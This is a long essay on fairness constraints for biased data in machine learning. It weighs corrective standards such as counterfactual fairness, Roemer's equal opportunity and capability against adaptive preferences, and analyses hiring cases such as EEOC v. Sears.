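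Where refusals follow career breaks, only demographic parity changes the outcome, and several equal selections produce the same 30 apparent mistakes. Real cases probably fall between the two columns, because applicants' files show only some of employers' reasons for refusing them. Richer data may therefore not help, since the more a file shows about why employers turned women away, the better a model can reproduce their refusals and the less an equal-opportunity constraint will correct.

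### Missing people, small samples and repeated bias

The results also change if the 30 qualified women are missing from the data, for example because they never applied and the employer kept records only of applicants. The data then contain 100 men, 50 of whom passed the test, and 70 women, 20 of whom passed. Equal opportunity still leads to the right rule, which is to accept everyone who passed. Demographic parity requires the model to accept half of the women as well as half of the men, so it accepts 15 women who failed.

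Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity is inadequate. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and work out when demographic parity also recovers the best classifier. The random refusals in the table meet their conditions.

Reweighing can correct wrong labels or missing people, but not always both at once. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, a quarter of each group is qualified. Suppose there are 240 women, of whom 60 are qualified. Half of the 60 are wrongly labelled negative, and two thirds of the 180 unqualified women are missing from the data. That leaves 120 women, 30 of them with positive labels. The women's recorded rate is 25 per cent, the same as the men's, so the record meets demographic parity and reweighing changes nothing, even though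 half the qualified women have the wrong label.

These results assume unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory on simulated samples that were missing some of the minority group's positive examples, using equalised odds as the constraint. The model had only seven parameters. Trained on 300 examples, it agreed with the best classifier about 84 per cent of the time on average, rising to 94 per cent with 3,000 examples and 98 per cent with 30,000. At 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better if no more than a fifth of the positive minority examples were missing. A small employer whose data has only mild bias might therefore end up with a worse model by applying the constraint.

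Unequal groups caused a more serious problem. When the best classifier selected 80 per cent of the majority and 50 per cent of the minority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42 per cent of minority cases. Akpinar and colleagues also found that equalised odds performed poorly when labels were wrong, as Blum and Stangl's theory predicts, but this is not evidence against using equal opportunity alone.

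Sharma and Deshpande extend the theory to bias that recurs at each stage of a process or in each new set of records, and find that recovery can then become impossible. Blum and Stangl's formula shows how this can happen. If the groups are equal in size and the best classifier misclassifies one person in four, equal opportunity works as long as fewer than two thirds of the qualified women have the wrong label. If each round of records mislabels 30 per cent of the qualified women whose labels were still correct, the share with wrong labels rises from 30 to 51, 66 and then 76 per cent. The method therefore works for three rounds and fails in the fourth.

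*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which changing positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group harmed fairness considerably more than under-representing the group did. Even when only a fifth of the group's positive labels had been changed, it was better to leave the whole group out of the training data. For the 50/20 record, that would mean training a model on the men alone and applying it to everyone. With the practical test in the files, such a model would select the right 50 women. This approach works only if whatever predicts success for men also predicts it for women. Blum and Stangl avoid that assumption by allowing each group its own rule.

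### Estimating the distortion directly

All these methods leave the distortion implicit. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) instead has developers write it as a small probabilistic program. For label bias, they specify how likely each recorded label is, given a person's true label and group. They can take these probabilities from knowledge of the field or estimate them from a small part of the data that has both biased and unbiased labels.

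If employers never hired an unqualified woman, the calculation for the 50/20 record is short:

qualified women = 20 / P(hired | qualified woman)

A probability of 0.4 implies 50 qualified women, and one of 0.8 implies 25. If the probability is 1, the record is already right. The record fits all three probabilities equally well. Writing the number down lets other people dispute it, whereas the other methods leave it implicit in a constraint or a set of weights.

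If the label is supposed to show who is qualified, the employer could estimate the probability by reassessing a random sample of the women who don't have the job. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) is about a similar case, in which biased labels mark the part of an image that belongs to an object, and a second expert can redraw them. The employer could also estimate the effect of discouragement by asking a sample of women whether they wanted the job but expected a refusal. But if the label is supposed to show what women would want had the job never been closed to them, nobody can supply an unbiased version for even a small sample.

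### One program under two histories

Suppose a developer trains a model under an equal-opportunity constraint, using files that record each person's sex, their result on the practical test, and whether they hold the job. The model selects 50 men and 50 women.

If employers had refused 30 qualified women at random, the constraint repairs the measurement, because the women it identifies could do the job and had applied for it.

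Now suppose the difference was independent of past restrictions, so that 30 of the 50 qualified women never wanted the job. If nothing in the files reveals who was interested, the data are unchanged and the program selects the same 50 women. The result still correctly identifies who can do the job, but treating it as a forecast of who would take the job, or a claim about who should hold it, overrides the 30 women's choices. An argument for equal numbers would then need a non-preference standard, one that does not rest on what the women want, and neither the theorem nor the data provides one.

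Blum and Stangl assume that the groups are equal. This is true of the women's qualifications in both histories, but true of their interest only in the first, and the program cannot check whether the assumption holds.

If the women's preferences had adapted, the data and the 50 names would again be the same. The model would be right about the 30 women's ability but wrong about their present interest. Whether it had repaired anything would depend on whether they would come to want the job under fairer conditions.

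## What a correction can aim at

In the history of adapted wants, 50 of the 100 women could do the well-paid job, but only 20 want it, and those 20 have it. A developer can write a program that selects 20, 35 or 50 women. To call any of these numbers correct, we need a corrective standard, which is a criterion for an unbiased output.

| Standard | What a correction should bring about | Does it rest on what people want? |
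|---|---|---|
| Present preference | What people want now | Yes |
| Informed preference | What they would want with all the facts and careful thought | Yes |
| No discrimination | What would have happened if nobody had discriminated | Only on wants they would have had in another society |
| Roemer's equal opportunity | Equal results for people who rank equally among those who share their circumstances | Within each group, but not between groups |
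| Need | Help for those who most lack something essential | No |
| Capability | Real access to important ways of living | Not for which options must be open, but for which ones people take up |

### Informed preference

On the economist John Harsanyi's influential definition of informed preference, a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A correction based on these preferences removes her mistakes but keeps her aims.

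London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use a similar distinction in a formal model of when an AI system benefits someone. They write *v* for a person's well-informed, considered values and *u* for any other preferences she might act on. Acting on *u* may do no harm when she is choosing between two pencils, but they call it a breakdown in agency when the choice is momentous and *u* conflicts with *v*. For example, someone who expects to send messages she will regret when she is drunk might install a program that blocks them, so that her considered values prevail over a passing desire.

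Suppose 10 of the 30 women who lost interest in the job wrongly believe that it involves constant night shifts, and would want it if they knew the truth. The other 20 know the facts and still don't want it. A correction based on informed preference would then aim at 30 women rather than 50.

This number depends on what counts as information. A woman can learn about a job by reading a description or by doing it for a month, but the month might also give her a new taste for the work. Harsanyi's definition does not settle whether such a trial reveals an informed preference or creates a new one. An employer could offer trials anyway and hire the women who ask to stay.

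### The outcome without discrimination

Another possible aim is the outcome that people would have had if nobody had discriminated. The best-known version in machine learning is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. For a woman with features *x*, this means that

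P(*Ŷ* as a woman = *y* | woman, *x*) = P(*Ŷ* as a man = *y* | woman, *x*)

for every possible output *y*. Both sides concern the same woman. The right-hand side is not the score of an actual man with her features, because her features might have been different if she had been a man.

Kusner and colleagues had historical bias in mind. In one of their examples, a prejudiced employer refuses to hire someone, who then has no income and defaults on a loan. The record of the default is accurate, but the default depended on the person's group, so a lender who acts on a perfect prediction of it violates the condition. The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to base predictions only on things that group membership does not affect.

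The data seldom contain such things, so the developer has to infer them from a causal model. Suppose everyone has an underlying inclination towards the well-paid job, spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both sexes. Men want the job if their inclination is above 50. Women want it only if theirs is above 80, because it has been closed to them. The calculation for a woman who doesn't want the job has three steps:

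1. Use what is known about her to infer her inclination, which must be between 0 and 80.
2. Change her sex in the model, which lowers the threshold to 50.
3. Work out what follows. She would want the job if her inclination is between 50 and 80, which has a probability of 30/80, or 37.5 per cent.

Each of the 80 women who don't want the job gets the same 37.5 per cent. Together this adds up to the 30 who are missing from the record, but we can't tell from it which women they are.

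A different model could fit the same record. Perhaps the 20 women who want the job would not have wanted it as men, while 50 of the other 80 would have. The totals are the same, but the conclusion about each woman is different. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data generally cannot settle which model is right, even data from experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

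They tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They assumed that entrance test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades all depend on race, sex and an unobserved quality they call knowledge. They also assumed, rather than found, that knowledge is distributed alike in every group, which is the WAE assumption with knowledge as the construct. When they predicted first-year grades from inferred knowledge alone, the root-mean-square error was 0.929, a modest loss of accuracy compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex.

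Counterfactual fairness also differs from asking what would have happened without discrimination. Even if past restrictions did not cause the difference between men's and women's interest, a woman who does not want the job might have wanted it had she been a man. Counterfactual fairness would then rule out using her lack of interest, just as it does when wants have adapted. Without discrimination, 50 women would be interested if wants had adapted, but only 20 if the difference were independent of past restrictions. Kusner and colleagues mention versions of their condition that restrict only the causal pathways someone considers unfair. To use one here, a developer would first have to decide whether the pathway from sex to interest is unjust.

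### A person formed in a just society

Imagining what one of these women would want if she had formed her wants in a just society requires choosing which just society to imagine. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness requires a prior choice of which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. In one world, employers have always hired women fairly but women still do most of the housework, and perhaps 35 women in 100 want the job. In another, men and women share the housework, and 40 in 100 of each want it. Employers don't discriminate in either world, yet in both, fewer women want the job than the 50 in 100 that a comparison with today's men suggests.

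It is also unclear how much the imagined woman's wants should count in deciding what to do for the actual one. Suppose a woman of 50 has taught for most of her life, but would have become an engineer in a just society. That is a reason to think she has lost something, and perhaps that someone owes her compensation. It is a weaker reason to offer her an engineering job now, because the imagined woman wanted that job as part of a different life, and the actual woman's skills, friends and attachments come from the life she has had.

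### Can sex vary on its own?

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a more basic objection. Causal models of this kind rely on modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one causal link without changing the others. The paper denies that this assumption holds for sex.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments. In the usual causal diagram, sex is a trait that causes people to choose certain departments. An analyst can then hold the choice of department fixed and vary sex to see whether admissions officers discriminated.

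Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that these patterns of choice are part of what sex is as a social category, rather than effects of it. They compare sex to being Catholic. An individual Catholic may reject the infallibility of the Pope, but if the Church abandoned the doctrine, being Catholic would mean something different. Similarly, being expected to study mathematics may be part of what it means to be a man in a society. If sex involved no such patterns or expectations, turning someone down because of her sex would be like turning her down for having attached earlobes, which is irrational and unkind but not the special wrong we call discrimination.

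The objection is especially serious for adapted wants. If women's lack of interest in the job is part of what being a woman means in their society, then changing a woman's sex while keeping everything else fixed is not well defined, so there may be no fact about what she would have wanted.

Kusner and colleagues regard a change of sex or race as shorthand for many more specific changes, which might be possible one at a time even if nobody could make them all together. Researchers make one such change when they randomise the names on job applications, which alters how employers perceive an applicant's race.

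Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) develop a similar reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from crimson to cyan has the same effect on the bird as changing it from scarlet to turquoise, so we can attribute the effect to the change from red to blue. Red is a more general description of crimson, not a further cause alongside it. They propose treating race the same way, as a general description of many lower-level features, including names and schooling. Race and its constituents then belong in separate models, so nobody has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

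This works if the different lower-level changes that could count as a change of race have nearly the same effect. That is plausible in a study of résumés, where the employer sees only a page or two. In one well-known experiment, applications with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. But it is much less plausible for the wants a person forms over a lifetime. Giving a girl a brother's schooling might affect her ambitions differently from giving her his share of the housework, and there is no obvious reason to count one rather than the other as the change of sex. Mossé and colleagues also accept that choosing which comparison to make remains a value judgement.

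Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would instead ask how the meaning of a social group might change if what constitutes the group changed. The study of Indian villages led by women partly answers this for one place, since it found a smaller gap between boys' and girls' ambitions there. This evidence is about a society, so it can't be used to score an individual woman.

### Roemer's equal opportunity

John Roemer's theory of equal opportunity divides people into types, whose members share the circumstances that society does not hold them responsible for, such as their sex or their parents' education. Whatever they do within those circumstances counts as effort. Because circumstances also influence effort, Roemer compares people by their rank within their own type, which doesn't require anyone to imagine them leading other lives. A steelworker and a professor who have each smoked for the median number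 of years for their type have been equally responsible, even if the steelworker has smoked much longer.

Let *v*ₜ(π) be the outcome for people at rank π in type *t*. The best policy maximises

∫ minₜ *v*ₜ(π) dπ, with π running from 0 to 1

That is, at each rank one takes the outcome of the type that does worst, and then averages over the ranks.

Suppose the two types are men and women, having the job counts as 1 and not having it as 0, and people are ranked by their interest in the job. In the 50/20 record, the top 20 per cent of each sex have the job, but only men have it in the next 30 per cent. The worse outcome at each rank is 1 for the top fifth of ranks and 0 for the rest, so the total is 0.2. With 70 places, the best possible total is 0.35, which the employer reaches by choosing the 35 most interested men and the 35 most interested women.

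The result satisfies demographic parity, but 15 of these women don't want the job. If the outcome is instead whether people have what they now want, and the 50 men without the job don't want it, everyone already scores 1 and nothing needs correcting. The employer therefore cannot use Roemer's formula to decide whether to count the job as an advantage for someone who no longer wants it.

The formula also gives the same result if women's lower interest has nothing to do with past restrictions, because it treats every difference between types as due to circumstance. Someone who thinks women are responsible for that difference would have to remove sex from the list of circumstances.

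### Need and its substitutes

A person can need something without wanting it, or without knowing that she lacks it. Need is therefore an attractive standard when wants may have adapted, but someone still has to measure that need.

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. Sen reports that 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Indifferent health alone, which leaves more room for judgement than illness, was reported by 45.6 per cent of the widowers and none of the widows. If a clinic had selected patients from equal numbers of widows and widowers by asking how they felt, about 95 per cent of its patients would have been men.

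Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so it is much more likely that they had come to regard poor health as normal than that almost all of them were well. The survey alone does not prove that they were as ill as the widowers, but comparisons between Indian states show that reported illness is a poor guide to health. People in Kerala live longer than people in Bihar but report far more illness.

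Low expectations can also increase need. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) describes household members as gaining from cooperation but having conflicting interests over how to divide the gains. A woman who attaches little importance to her own well-being is likely to get a worse deal. If her family then gives her less food or medical care, her health may decline even though she complains little.

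The American health model that used cost as a stand-in for need had a similar fault, although it did not rely on what patients said about themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the extra-care programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

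Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring 3 per cent when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. In a separate simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the original model's threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The model's maker also tested a label that combined health with cost, which removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same scores.

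This is strong evidence that changing the label can correct a model without any constraint on its selection rates. The change worked because the records already contained a better measure of need. Even that measure may be too low for people who see doctors less often, since undiagnosed illnesses are not recorded. In Singur, a better label would have required medical examinations.

Need is a less useful standard for correcting the 50/20 record. If the 30 women who lost interest in the well-paid job are poor, they need income, but the job is only one way to provide it. If they are financially comfortable, that standard gives no reason to offer them the job. Either way, the standard does not imply that 50 women should have the job.

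### Capability

In their capability approach, Sen and Nussbaum focus on what people are really able to do and be, which depends on more than money. A library does not enable a woman to read if she never learned how, or if custom forbids her to go there.

London and Heidari formalise this idea by defining a person's freedom *Q* as the set of all the lives she could achieve:

*Q* = { *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) }

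Here *x* stands for the resources available to her, *s* for the conditions of her society, *c* for her characteristics, such as skills and health, and *f* for a way of using the resources. *Q* contains the result of every *x* and *f* she could choose. Within *Q*, London and Heidari identify the lives that meet a minimum level of each basic capability on Nussbaum's list of ten, and the lives that are best by her own considered values.

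Anyone who interacts with her, directly or through an AI system, must leave her at least one life that meets all the minimums, if she had one before. For each of the lives that were best by her own values, they must also leave her that life or one at least as good. A system gives her a meaningful benefit if it improves either her access to basic capabilities or the best lives open to her. Anything else it enables her to do, such as starting music by speaking to a loudspeaker, is a weak benefit.

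In the history of adapted wants, the capability standard requires that all 50 qualified women could really have the job if they chose it. Employers improve *s* when they stop turning women away, and a job advertisement adds to *x* because London and Heidari count information as a resource. If only 20 women then take the job, the numbers are unchanged, but the other 30 have an option they lacked before. The hiring record cannot show this improvement because it contains only what people did.

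The model is less helpful in deciding how much this new option is worth. If a woman's considered values have adapted, the job is no better by those values than her present life, so opening it to her does not advance her plans. This may be true even if the job tempts her. If it offers more money but less time with her children, neither life is better in both respects, so the formula shows no gain, although she now has a choice. Opening the job counts as a meaningful benefit only if it improves a basic capability, such as control over her environment. London and Heidari treat people's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work, so their model gives no way to distinguish an adapted value from any other.

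It does offer a useful guard against paternalism. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a woman is so absorbed in conversation that she boards a downtown train when she meant to go uptown, and her friend pulls her off. London and Heidari consider this justified because four conditions hold:

- The friend knows what she would choose by her own considered values.
- She is unaware of a fact that would change her choice.
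- There is no time to tell her.
- The burden on her is small compared with the cost of the mistake.

A career service that hid all other vacancies from the 30 women, to steer them towards the well-paid job, would fail this test. Twenty of them know the facts and don't want the job. The other ten are wrong about the night shifts, but the service could simply tell them the truth.

### Lowering the stakes

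All the standards so far could lead a developer to focus on a single decision. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness and argues that it can preserve injustice even when the decision is perfectly accurate. His main example is the risk scores that American courts use to decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Discrimination has exposed many Black Americans to conditions that make crime more likely. A perfectly accurate score would therefore rate more Black defendants as high-risk, and detaining them would add to the disadvantage.

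Green's alternative is substantive algorithmic fairness. He first asks whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, reformers can try to reduce the disparity before people reach the decision, which he calls the relational response. They can also reduce the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision, which he calls the structural response. For defendants, the relational response might mean better access to education and housing, and the structural response might mean supporting high-risk defendants instead of detaining them. Green considers these responses before asking whether an algorithm would help.

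A relational response would change the conditions that led the women in the 50/20 record to lose interest in the job, for instance by letting girls see women doing it. A structural response would make less depend on having the job, perhaps by improving pay and security in the work the women do now. This would help the 30 women without requiring any of them to change what they want.

Green's method gives little guidance to an employer with 70 places to fill this month, and he says it is not a precise roadmap. Using it also requires knowing whether a hierarchy produced the disparity. But it shows that a correction doesn't have to change who gets the job.

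### The case for leaving present preferences alone

Since every standard has difficulty with adapted wants, perhaps a correction should respect what people want now. One argument for this is that all wants have causes that people did not choose. If the women's lack of interest is suspect because the job was closed to them, the men's interest may be suspect because they were raised to expect the job. A rule that discounted every want with an unfair history would discount most of anyone's preferences.

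A correction can also misjudge individual women. In the counterfactual fairness calculation, each woman who did not want the job would have had a 37.5 per cent chance of wanting it as a man. A program that treated all 80 of these women as secretly interested would misjudge 50 of them, even if its causal model were right. A woman who declines may also know things about her own life that no record contains, such as how her family would react or how her colleagues would treat her.

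These are good reasons not to override a refusal, but they do not justify withholding the offer. Respecting a woman's decision to turn down a job is different from predicting that she will turn it down and never telling her about it. If the prediction is right, she loses little by hearing about the job. If it is wrong, or if her wants change once the job is open to her, she gains an option she would not have had.

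The argument is also weaker for people whose preferences are still forming. A girl of 12 may have no settled view about the job, and so no present preference to leave alone. If the employer keeps hiring 50 men and 20 women, she will learn partly from that pattern.

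## Hiring and the claim that women were not interested

Employers accused of discrimination sometimes reply that their hiring records reflect what women want. The best-known dispute of this kind is the Seventh Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears, Roebuck & Company* (1988), an appeal over commission sales jobs at a large American retailer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, accused Sears of keeping women out of these jobs between 1973 and 1980. Sears answered that most women preferred other work. A trial judge accepted this argument in 1986 after 135 days of hearings, and the appeals court upheld the decision, with one judge dissenting in part.

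Commission staff mostly sold expensive goods such as furnaces, roofing and sewing machines, while other sales staff earned an hourly wage selling cheaper goods such as clothes and cosmetics. In their first year, commission staff typically earned about twice as much. According to the agency's figures, which Schultz and Petterson cite, women were 61 per cent of applicants for full-time sales work, 27 per cent of new full-time commission staff and about 75 per cent of non-commission staff.

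### How large the difference would have to be

Suppose Sears chose at random among the applicants who wanted commission work, and paid no attention to their sex. If *w* is the share of female applicants who wanted it and *m* the share of male applicants, women's share of the new staff would be

0.61*w* / (0.61*w* + 0.39*m*) = 0.27

which gives

*w* / *m* = (27/61) / (73/39) ≈ 0.24

Women who applied for sales work would have to be about a quarter as likely as men to want a commission job. If 50 in 100 men wanted one, only about 12 in 100 women would. For the 50/20 record, the ratio would have to be 0.4.

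This calculation does not account for differences in qualification. On average, the women who applied were younger and less educated than the men, and had less experience with commission selling and with the goods involved. The agency's statistician therefore adjusted for age, education, the job applied for and three kinds of experience. The adjustments lowered the share of women he expected among the new staff, so a smaller difference in interest would be enough to explain the remaining gap.

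| Adjustment for applicants' characteristics | Women's expected share of new staff | Interest ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 0.24 |
| Regression | 49.5% | 0.38 |
| Comparing applicants with the same combination of characteristics | 40.3% | 0.55 |
| The same comparison, as later revised | 37.2% | 0.62 |

On the last line, men need only be 1.6 times as likely as women to want the job, which is much easier to believe than four times. But adjusting for experience can hide earlier discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women want commission work equally, but earlier employers have hired only 40 of the men and 10 of the women for it. If Sears hires half of the experienced applicants of each sex, it takes 20 men and 5 women. The unadjusted ratio is 0.25 and the adjusted ratio is 1. The adjusted ratio correctly reflects Sears's equal treatment of equally experienced applicants, but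 fewer women had experience because other employers had refused them.

The data had a more basic weakness, because Sears's application form did not distinguish commission jobs from other sales jobs. The agency counted everyone who had not asked only for non-sales work. The courts found this pool too broad, and the objection is fair, since many of these applicants may have wanted to sell clothes. But the ambiguity came from Sears's own form. Interview guides used at two stores in the late 1970s gave some indication of what applicants wanted. According to the agency, women were about 40 per cent of the applicants who considered themselves most ready, willing and able to sell installed home improvements. Yet they were 1.7 per cent of full-time commission hires in 1973, apparently in that line of goods, and never more than 10.5 per cent in later years. The trial judge gave this analysis little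 weight, and two stores are a small sample, but it was the only evidence based on asking applicants about the work itself.

By the agency's count, women's share of full-time commission hires rose from 9.9 per cent in 1972 to 31.1 per cent in 1975. If women were 61 per cent of applicants throughout, their interest relative to men's would have had to quadruple in three years to explain the rise, from an interest ratio of 0.07 to 0.29. Among part-time commission hires, women were 52 per cent in Sears's Midwestern territory and 35 per cent elsewhere. If the mix of applicants was similar, women in the Midwest would have had to be about twice as interested, relative to men, as women elsewhere.

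Judge Cudahy, who wrote the partial dissent, thought the rise in the share of women looked more like a change in hiring than in women's aspirations. In 1974 Sears fully introduced a plan to hire more women and minorities into jobs where they were scarce. The majority replied that the share of women had nearly doubled between 1972 and 1973, before the plan. The trial judge had attributed the increase to more part-time jobs, safer pay, better day care and the example of successful saleswomen. Cudahy pointed out that three of these four changes came only in 1977.

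Cudahy's argument is stronger. A hiring target can raise the number of women hired without changing what anyone wants, but only if enough women are willing to take the jobs. Many of the women hired by 1975 were probably willing to do the work a few years earlier, much as women applied for jobs on the Chinese job board as soon as employers stopped asking for men. This does not show that men and women were equally interested.

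### Who shaped the interest

Schultz and Petterson point out that the defence depends on two claims. One is that women are less interested in the job than men, by enough to account for the gap. The other is that the employer did not cause their lack of interest. If the employer discouraged women from seeking the job, it is responsible for the result.

The claim about cause raises the question of adaptive preference, but only in relation to one employer. If women came to want a job less because it was closed to them, they really are less interested, so the arithmetic supports the employer and the outcome depends on who closed the job. The defence fails if Sears did, but succeeds if families, schools or other retailers did, even though the women's preference is just as adaptive. Ten employers who had all turned women away could therefore each defend themselves by blaming the other nine.

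Milkman's *Women's History and the Sears Case* reproduces the list of reasons Sears gave for women avoiding commission work. Some are tastes, whatever formed them, such as a preference for keeping busy and a dislike of "dog-eat-dog" competition. Others are fears about what would happen, such as customers not accepting a woman in departments like hardware, or the woman failing and losing the job. A woman with these fears may want the job and still not seek it. The list also includes unfamiliarity with the goods, which training could remove.

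Another reason was financial risk. Until 1977, Sears gave commission sellers a weekly advance, part of which they could lose if their sales fell short. Sears then introduced a basic salary with a smaller commission, partly to attract women, and the trial judge accepted that women became more willing to take the jobs. At least some of their earlier reluctance was therefore a response to terms that Sears had set.

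The appeals court described the question of whether interest or opportunity comes first as "a chicken-egg problem". It added that the agency could have called witnesses who had wanted commission jobs and been turned away, though the agency had called none. Their testimony would have been good evidence of exclusion, but it could not have shown that women's wants had adapted, because a woman who had stopped wanting the job would have had no rejection to describe.

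The agency had to prove discrimination, so uncertainty about the source of women's interest counted against it. Its statistics assumed that male and female applicants were equally interested. This is the WAE assumption, with present interest as the construct. The trial judge called it unfounded and said it fatally undermined the analysis. But even if interest was unequal, the difference may not have been large enough to explain the record. In the dispute over promotions, the agency tried assuming that men were 1.5, 2 or 3 times as interested as women. The majority objected that the true figure might be higher. Cudahy thought a factor of three was already near the limit of what was plausible, and that Sears should have had to prove anything larger.

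### Two historians

Each side called a historian of women's work. Rosalind Rosenberg testified for Sears that men and women differ in what they expect and want from a job. She said that many women chose work that fitted around their families over better-paid work, and that the agency had wrongly assumed they would choose as men did. She concluded that a difference between the sexes is not always evidence of discrimination.

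Alice Kessler-Harris testified for the agency that what looks like women's choice depends heavily on the jobs open to them. She cited women who kept taverns in the nineteenth century and women who entered heavy industry during the Second World War. She said women had "never failed to take the jobs offered" where opportunities had existed.

Rosenberg replied that this went further than Kessler-Harris's own books, which gave considerable weight to cultural norms. Rosenberg quoted a passage in which Kessler-Harris wrote that women typically chose jobs reflecting the values of the home. But in the same passage, Kessler-Harris also wrote that such choices, regulated by social norms, "could hardly be said to be free". The agency's lawyer then read out sentences Rosenberg had omitted, in which Kessler-Harris wrote that these norms also supported limits on women's access to jobs. The judge found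 Rosenberg more convincing and thought Kessler-Harris had relied on isolated examples.

The two historians could both have been largely right. Rosenberg's evidence was mainly about what women wanted, and Kessler-Harris described in her books how they came to want it. At the trial, however, Kessler-Harris made the stronger claim that women had always taken good jobs when they could. A single group of women who declined such jobs would refute that claim, but not the view that restricted opportunities had helped form women's preferences. That view was harder to use against Sears because it left open how much of the restriction Sears had caused.

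### People who did not apply

In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court had already dealt with people who want a job but expect to be refused. The case concerned a trucking company that had kept minority workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. The company argued that workers who had never applied had lost nothing. The Court disagreed, saying that if an employer put a "Whites Only" sign on the office door, the victims would include people who read the sign and stayed away. An employer can send the same message through its recruiting, its treatment of applicants, and even the racial make-up of its workforce.

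A person who did not apply still had to prove that they would have applied without the discrimination, which the Court admitted would often be difficult. The Court described someone who still wants the job but is discouraged from applying because it would be "a futile gesture". Read literally, the test might also cover a man who lost interest because of the company's practices, since he too would have applied without them. But he would have to testify that he had not wanted the job and that he would have wanted it under other conditions. The Court did say that the worst effects of discrimination reach "the very hope of self-realization", which comes close to describing an adapted preference.

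The *Wards Cove* case of 1989, about two salmon canneries, shows that it matters a great deal at what stage a court considers people who were put off applying. In *Teamsters*, the government had already proved a pattern of discrimination, and the remaining question was who should benefit from the remedy. The cannery workers needed to count people who had been put off applying to show that there was a case to answer. They compared the many minority workers in low-paid cannery jobs with the few in better jobs that required similar skills. The Supreme Court held that cannery workers were too broad a group for this comparison, because most of them had not sought the better jobs. It reasoned that if nothing deterred qualified minority workers from applying, the employer should be judged by how it treated those who did apply.

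That condition matters because a comparison of applicants leaves out people who were discouraged from applying. The comparison is fair only after someone has shown that nobody stayed away for fear of being refused, and workers in this case had testified that they did. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Court worried that relying on racial disparities alone would lead employers to adopt quotas. In his dissent, Justice Stevens compared the canneries to a plantation economy (Education Week, 1989).

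### How judges decided

Schultz and Petterson collected 117 claims from published cases between 1967 and 1989 in which an employer argued that women or minorities were not interested in the jobs. The table shows how often the courts rejected this argument and so sided with the workers.

| Period | Race cases | Sex cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1977 | 37 of 43 (86.0%) | 6 of 11 (54.5%) |
| 1978–1989 | 8 of 20 (40.0%) | 25 of 43 (58.1%) |
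| Whole period | 45 of 63 (71.4%) | 31 of 54 (57.4%) |

Over the whole period, workers did better in race cases than in sex cases, but the difference comes entirely from the earlier years. With so few cases, a gap of 14 points would arise by chance about one time in nine if the underlying rates were the same. The fall in race cases from 86 to 40 per cent is much harder to explain by chance.

Schultz and Petterson compared the evidence workers brought and concluded that weaker cases could not fully explain the fall after 1977. They found that judges appointed by presidents of both parties had become more willing to accept the defence, even in strong cases. Published cases are not typical of all disputes, and coding written opinions may miss things that mattered at trial. Still, the study suggests that the outcome depended partly on what judges assumed about where people's wants come from.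 In the early race cases, judges assumed that a discriminatory labour market had limited minority workers' aspirations, whereas in sex cases they tended to assume that upbringing or biology had settled women's preferences before any employer was involved.

Schultz rejects that assumption. She argues that labour markets and workplaces largely shape people's aspirations, so a woman's interest in a job depends on whether she has seen women hired, promoted and accepted in it. In a later article, *Taking Sex Discrimination Seriously*, she adds that practices at work produce many of the group differences that employers cite to justify inequality. If so, employers who claim they played no part in women's lack of interest will often be wrong.

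The evidence supports a weaker version of her view. In the Indian villages, boys' and girls' ambitions differed before they had careers, so workplaces cannot be the only cause of the difference. But the gap was smaller where women led the council. An employer's past hiring may likewise be one cause of the lack of interest it later observes among women.

### From the sales manual to the hiring model

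Milkman describes a Sears manual, first issued in 1953, that profiled the ideal "Big Ticket Salesman" as energetic and fond of tools. Sears based this profile partly on the test scores of men it had already hired for the job. One part of the test, the Vigor scale, asked applicants whether they had a low-pitched voice, swore often, or had boxed or played football.

Sears believed that a woman who scored 9 on this scale would behave like a man who scored 14. For many other jobs it set separate target scores for men and women, but it used a single target for commission sales, so a man with 14 had an ideal score and a woman with 9 was a poor risk. Sears said that the tests mattered little in practice, but the method has the same weakness as training a model on past appointments. If most of the people chosen before were men, traits more common among men will look like signs of a good salesperson.

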